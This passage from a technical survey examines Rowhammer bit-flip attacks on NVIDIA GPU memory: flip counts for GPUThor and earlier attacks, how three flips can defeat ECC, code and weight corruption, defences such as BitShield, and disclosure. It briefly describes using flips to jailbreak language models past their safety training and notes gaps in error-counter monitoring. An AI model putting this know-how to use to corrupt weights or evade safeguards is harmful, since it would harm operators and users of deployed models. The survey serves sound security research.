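| InceptionV3 | 6.6% shorter | 69.9% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 1.3% longer | 56.7% | 0.1% |

The running time changed by less than 7%, so a monitor that checks only for crashes or large delays would probably miss the attack. Four networks ran slightly faster, perhaps because the altered library skipped some computation.

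The attacker has to know which versions of PyTorch and cuBLAS the victim uses, but does not need the network's weights. The experiment also assumes that ECC is off and that the victim's network stays loaded on the card. An attacker with this much access could overwrite the weights instead, but changing the code avoids checks on the weights.

### How code attacks compare with weight attacks

Code attacks require knowledge of the victim's software instead of its weights:

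| Attack | What the attacker must know | Transfer to other networks | Visible to a weight checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHammer | architecture, weights and sample inputs | new search for each network | yes, if it covers the altered weights |
| GPUHammer | number format and rough location of the weights | same bit position in other FP16 networks, with repeated attempts | yes, if it covers the altered weight |
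| FrameFlip | mathematics library | nine branches harmed all ten networks tested | no |
| Attack on compiled networks | structure and compiler | about 70% of selected bits, for the same structure | no |
| GPUBreach | PyTorch and cuBLAS versions | one branch ruined all five networks tested | no |

The transfer results are limited in practice because a software update can move or change the targeted instruction, and the attacker may then have to repeat the search. The live attacks and the library experiments involved only image classifiers, so they do not show how well the same changes would work on language models.

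A few test pictures with known answers would expose these attacks, even when the weights pass a checksum. Li and colleagues tested FrameFlip against DeepDyve, a defence that uses a smaller network to check the main network's answers. Both networks used the damaged library, so they almost never agreed, and DeepDyve's false-alarm rate rose to 99.42%. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of the defence, since recalculating an answer with the same library cannot correct it. But alarms for almost every answer would give an operator good reason to investigate.

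### Extending checksums to code

*BitShield*, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, defends against these attacks by adding checks on the program as well as the weights to the TVM compiler. The checks are part of the network's own calculation so that an attacker cannot easily disable them with another flip. In tests against attackers who knew the defence, BitShield stopped an average of 97.51% of attacks and slowed the networks by 2.47%.

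To check a shared library, the operator would need a reference value stored separately. FrameFlip changes the copy that the operating system keeps in memory, and the system continues to supply this altered copy to programs. Comparing the running code with the cached copy would therefore not detect the change. Lin and colleagues report that users cannot inspect library code loaded on a graphics card. NVIDIA would probably have to provide the check there.

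## 2026: far more flips, and errors that ECC does not stop

Error-correcting code (ECC) would have repaired all eight flips that GPUHammer found on an RTX A6000 in 2025, so NVIDIA's advice to switch it on was sound at the time. In 2026, researchers found thousands of times more flips on the same model of card, and some were close enough together to defeat ECC.

### From 16 flips per gigabyte to 377,000

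Three attacks from the spring of 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, used bit flips in a graphics card's memory to take full control of the host computer. They corrupted the card's page tables, which record where each program's data is stored, so a few flips in the right places were enough. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes an account of GeForge in which an attack on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, gave unrestricted command access to the host. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched off, but GPUBreach worked even with it on.

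GPUThor followed in August. Lin and colleagues tested it on four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, all with GDDR6 memory and with ECC off, and compared the results with the counts from the earlier papers:

| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
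| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |

TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer instead of 94.8, but this difference is small compared with the increase from GDDRHammer to GPUThor.

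The researchers' headline claim of up to 23,500 times more flips compares GPUThor's result on the A5000 with GPUHammer's on the A6000. When they ran both methods on the same A5000, GPUHammer's found 658 flips and GPUThor's found 94,389, or 143 times as many. On the A6000, the ratio was about 2,600. Part of the headline figure therefore comes from the A5000 being unusually vulnerable.

GPUThor improved on earlier attacks by concentrating the hammering on fewer rows. Attackers also access decoy rows to divert target row refresh (TRR), and earlier attacks on graphics cards accessed the decoys as often as the rows that did the damage. Attacks on processor memory had stopped doing this years before, but graphics cards tend to merge repeated requests for the same row into one. Lin and colleagues prevented the merging and worked out how often TRR acts. GPUThor could then activate a row up to 110,000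 times in one refresh round, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer.

The results confirm that GPUHammer had fallen just short of flipping many slightly sturdier cells. For example, the A5000's most sensitive cell needed 15,800 activations, more than that of any of the other three cards, yet the A5000 produced the most flips overall. GPUThor found about one flip per second on this card, whereas GPUHammer had taken about 120 hours to find eight on the A6000.

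### Finding a cell for a destructive weight

If the rest of the A6000's memory resembles the four banks tested, GPUThor could flip about 5.5 million cells, compared with about 770 for GPUHammer. GPUThor's count per gigabyte is close to that of the DDR3 module on which DeepHammer destroyed the accuracy of 8-bit image classifiers in 2020.

An attacker still has to place the right weight on the right cell, which depends on how finely they can shift the victim's data. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver normally allocates memory in 2 MB pages. Each page has 16.8 million bit positions, so if 5.5 million weak cells are spread evenly over the card, there is an average of about one weak cell for every three positions, counting across all pages. If half the cells flip in the required direction, about 15% of positions have at least one usable cell.

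That would be enough for an attack that has several destructive bits to choose from. Guo and colleagues found 52 bits in the BF16 version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could each ruin its score on a multiple-choice test. About eight of them would have a matching cell on this card. With GPUHammer's 770 cells, the chance that at least one of the 52 had a match would have been about 0.1%. The memory manager that GPUHammer relied on makes placement much easier because it moves data in steps of 256 bytes, which gives each position about 2,700 weak cells.

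A chain of flips against an 8-bit network also looks more realistic. When Yao and colleagues kept only 1% of the weak cells in their module, about 9% of the positions in a page had a match, compared with 15% on the A6000, and DeepHammer's search still destroyed three of four networks. However, DeepHammer placed each flip in a separate 4 KB page. With 2 MB pages, an attacker has far fewer pages to move independently, and a small network may fit in one.

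No experiment has yet confirmed these estimates of what the memory would allow. Lin and colleagues tested GPUThor on page tables and ECC, but not on a neural network.

### How three errors can pass as one

ECC stores check bits with each block of data. One way to understand its limits is to give every bit in the block a label with an odd number of 1s. When the memory controller reads the block, the check bits produce a pattern that combines the labels of all the wrong bits. Each digit of the pattern is 1 if an odd number of those labels have a 1 in that place. Suppose four of the bits have these labels:

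A = 00111, B = 01011, C = 10011, D = 11111

| Wrong bits | Pattern | What the controller does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00111 | finds A's label and inverts A | correct data |
| A and B | 01100 | finds an even number of 1s, which no label has | reports an uncorrectable error |
| A, B and C | 11111 | finds D's label and inverts D | four wrong bits, counted as a successful repair |

Two labels with an odd number of 1s always combine into a pattern with an even number, so the controller can detect the error but can't identify which bits to repair. Three such labels combine into a pattern with an odd number of 1s, which can match the label of a bit that did not flip.

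NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, so Lin and colleagues inferred the layout from which errors the A6000 repaired. They concluded that each 32 bytes of data form two interleaved blocks of 16 bytes, each with one byte of check bits. This layout cannot be full SECDED, which detects every double error. A SECDED code with eight check bits can cover at most 120 data bits, because each data and check bit needs its own eight-bit label with an odd number of 1s, and only 128 such labels exist. The inferred blocks have 128 data bits. Either the real layout differs slightly from the inferred one, or some double errors are mistaken for single errors.

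### What happened with ECC off and on

With ECC off, GPUThor's flips on the four cards included 387 pairs and two triples in which all the flips fell within the same 16 bytes. ECC could not have corrected any of these groups. The A5000 had 306 of the pairs and both triples, the A6000 had 53 pairs, and the other two cards had 28 pairs between them.

Several flips can land in the same block even if the weak cells do not cluster. If the A5000's 94,389 flips were scattered at random over the four banks, about 266 pairs would share a block, not far below the 306 observed. For the A6000, random scatter would give 49 pairs, and the researchers found 53. The number of pairs grows with the square of the flip density and the number of triples with its cube, so doubling the flips gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples. ECC had seemed so reliable because the known flips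 were sparse. With GPUHammer's 770 cells on the whole A6000, the chance of finding even one pair was about one in 10,000.

The researchers then repeated the attack with ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in the cloud and the provider did not let users enable ECC. Across four banks, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. In the silent case, three bits flipped in one block, and the controller inverted a fourth and logged the error as corrected.

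Some news reports mix up these two experiments. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) attributes the 387 double errors to tests with ECC on and reports that the attack took over the host from all four cards under ECC. The researchers demonstrated the takeover under ECC only on the A6000.

### Crashing a card and corrupting a network

An uncorrectable error stops every program on these cards and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud machine offline for almost a quarter of the time, based on the measured rate of about one such error per hour and 0.3 hours for each recovery. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected, and Nvidia workstation GPUs are firmly* (2026) gives a lower rate of one reset every two hours. The card also replaces the affected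 row with a spare after each error. A bank has eight spare rows, and the A6000 marked itself as defective after the ninth error, within 18 hours.

For a neural network, this is an outage. The service stops answering, the operator notices, and the network works normally again once someone resets the card and reloads the weights. The corrupted data stays readable for about 10 milliseconds before the card shuts down, so the network could produce only a few wrong results.

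Only silent corruption could destroy accuracy in the usual sense, where the network keeps running and gives bad answers. The Next Web warns that such corruption could leave a model with a wrong weight that nobody will find. The evidence is one event in about four days of hammering, and the affected memory did not contain a model.

Even a reliable group of three weak cells would be hard to use against weights. Each cell flips only if it holds the right value. With random data, all three do so one time in eight, and exactly two do so three times in eight. Two flips crash the card and can lead it to retire the row. GPUHammer's method of moving the victim's data and trying again would therefore often end in a crash, although an attacker who knows the weights could predict which placements are safe.

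The flips also have to hit bits that can ruin the network. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, and a silent error leaves four wrong bits in it. If their positions were random, at least one would be a top exponent bit about 23% of the time. Many enlarged weights are harmless because a later step discards their output, so the share of triples that ruin a network would be below 23%.

ECC still protects well against simple weight flips. On the A6000, it would correct nearly all of the 57,000 flips found in the four banks, and most of the remaining errors would cause crashes.

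For an attacker who gains control of the card, taking over the host is easier. Lin and colleagues did this with ECC on, in an experiment where no other customer used the card. They needed about four days to find suitable cells without triggering a shutdown, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The silent triple error worked even with the IOMMU on, because the card kept running. Double errors worked only with the IOMMU off, because the attacker had to finish within the 10 milliseconds before the shutdown.

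The silent error gave the attacker's program write access to all of the card's memory. The program could overwrite weights through ordinary memory writes, and the controller would calculate valid check bits for the false values, so ECC would not report a problem. GPUBreach had used such access, with ECC off, to alter a mathematics library's code. None of the published attacks described here has degraded a network's accuracy with ECC on, but the access that GPUThor obtained would be enough to do it. An attacker with that access would not need to find destructive bits that Rowhammer can flip.

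### Physical attacks on language models

The attacks that ruin language models with one to three flips are simulations, as are SilentStriker and the other searches for longer sets of bits. Lin and colleagues' GPUBreach paper cites an earlier attack on graphics memory that used Rowhammer to jailbreak language models, making them answer requests that their safety training should make them refuse. This attack shows that physical flips can change a language model's behaviour, but it does not make the model collapse, because a jailbroken model is useful to the attacker only if it still writes coherent text.

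The exception is Yan and colleagues, who claim to have flipped a chosen bit of a small language model in ordinary computer memory. Their claim does not fit what is known about Rowhammer, and nobody has independently confirmed it. Researchers have therefore not yet convincingly shown a language model collapsing from physical bit flips, with ECC on or off.

With ECC off, the remaining obstacles look small. GPUHammer's most damaging cells would also have hit the top exponent bit in BF16. A 48 GB card such as the A6000 can hold up to about 24 billion BF16 weights if nothing else needs the memory, which is enough for most of the models in the simulated attacks. GPUThor found thousands of times more vulnerable cells than GPUHammer did. The most likely reason for the gap in the evidence is that the teams working on graphics cards in 2026 concentrated on taking over the whole machine, which is a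 more serious security failure.

### How much danger for models in data centres?

The largest commercial models mostly run on accelerators with HBM, and researchers have not yet flipped a bit in this memory from a program running on the card. Lin and colleagues ran GPUThor on 1 GB of memory in one HBM card, an A30, at several hammering strengths and found no flips. They also found none on an RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X, or on cards from the newer Ada generation with GDDR6. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA tried the same access patterns on GDDR6X and HBM2e cards and saw no flips.

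These results are better evidence than GPUHammer's failure on an A100, because GPUThor hammers much harder. It achieved 110,000 activations on GDDR6, well above the roughly 20,000 that flipped bits in HBM2 in laboratory tests. If the A30 allows a similar rate, weak hammering does not explain why it showed no flips. The researchers suggest that these cards may have different versions of TRR. GPUThor's access patterns are fitted to the defence in one kind of GDDR6, so a different defence might need different patterns. Memory type alone does not explain which cards resist the attack, since a laptop RTX 3080 with Ampere hardware and GDDR6 also withstood it.

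Lin and colleagues argue that the A100's ECC, which is no stronger than SECDED, could not stop a silent triple error, although the A100 can limit crashes by confining an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it. An attacker would first have to produce three flips in one block of the A100's HBM2e memory, and nobody has reported even one flip in that memory. The Next Web, citing another outlet, goes further than the researchers and reports that GPUThor could still take over machines with an A100. Newer HBM3 and GDDR7 memory adds on-die ECC, which the researchers still consider vulnerable to several flips at once.

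Whether a card is shared matters as much as the hardware, because an attacker cannot rent time on cards that a company reserves for its own model. The Next Web objects that an unshared card can still run untrusted code, for example from a downloaded model, a software package in a training script or an AI agent in a restricted environment. This is a fair point about takeovers of the machine, but with a stable service that only answers queries, the attacker would first have to get such code onto the card.

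Large models also occupy several cards. A model with 70 billion BF16 weights takes up about 140 GB, so it needs at least three A6000s. An attacker on one of them can reach only the weights stored there. This limits which bits the attacker can flip more than it limits the damage, because later steps of the calculation use each card's results. The first few blocks, where researchers have often found destructive bits, may all be on one card, so an attacker on another card would have to look for weak spots elsewhere in the model.

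Secret weights are a stronger obstacle, because all the efficient searches for destructive bits in language models need the weights, with the partial exception of methods that target only high-precision parameters. But companies often build on published models, and destructive bit positions tend to survive further training. GPUBreach also copied a language model's weights out of graphics memory, so secrecy may fail once an attacker controls the card. GPUHammer's method does not need the weights and might also work on a BF16 language model, but that has not been tested.

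Researchers and security companies disagree about how practical these attacks are. TechRadar quotes Andrew Kwong, a co-author of GDDRHammer, saying his team's attack results in "complete compromise of the machine." The security company Kaspersky calls the results of the three spring attacks fairly modest and treats the takeover of a cloud provider through a rented card as hypothetical. Google paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward. Around the time of the spring attacks, Sims noted in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer in use outside research. This is weak reassurance, because an operator may blame faulty hardware for a crashed card or a damaged model.

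Smaller models on rented Ampere workstation cards are the most exposed. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered the A6000 or A4000 with ECC off by default. An attacker who shares such a card with the victim needs only isolated flips, and GPUThor produces many of them.

### NVIDIA's notice and the planned code release

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon. CyberInsider (2026) reports that they kept the work confidential until NVIDIA published new guidance. NVIDIA issued its notice on 21 August, and the paper came out four days later.

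OSG says a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. In its bulletin, it tells administrators to enable ECC, to check that the IOMMU is actively restricting the card's access to main memory, and to start with shared machines that have GDDR6 cards. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also advises operators to monitor error reports and limit untrusted programs. The advice to enable ECC is reasonable even though GPUThor can get past it, because ECC still corrects isolated flips and the IOMMU blocks the takeover by double errors.

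Monitoring should work well against a careless attacker, because hammering a card with ECC on produces a stream of corrected errors. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand. A silent triple error, which can corrupt a running network, also does not trigger a row replacement, so an operator who looks only at row replacements would miss it.

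A lasting fix requires different hardware. The researchers suggest stronger error correction that can handle several wrong bits, or memory that counts activations and refreshes threatened rows before their bits flip. Stronger correction would probably use more memory and reduce speed more than the present ECC does, and the overhead of activation counting on graphics cards is still unknown.

The team planned to release its attack code on 15 November 2026. After the paper came out, TechRadar reported that there was still no patch or CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Public code would let other groups check the flip counts on more cards and test whether the single silent error on the A6000 was rare. It would also make the attack available to people with less expertise.
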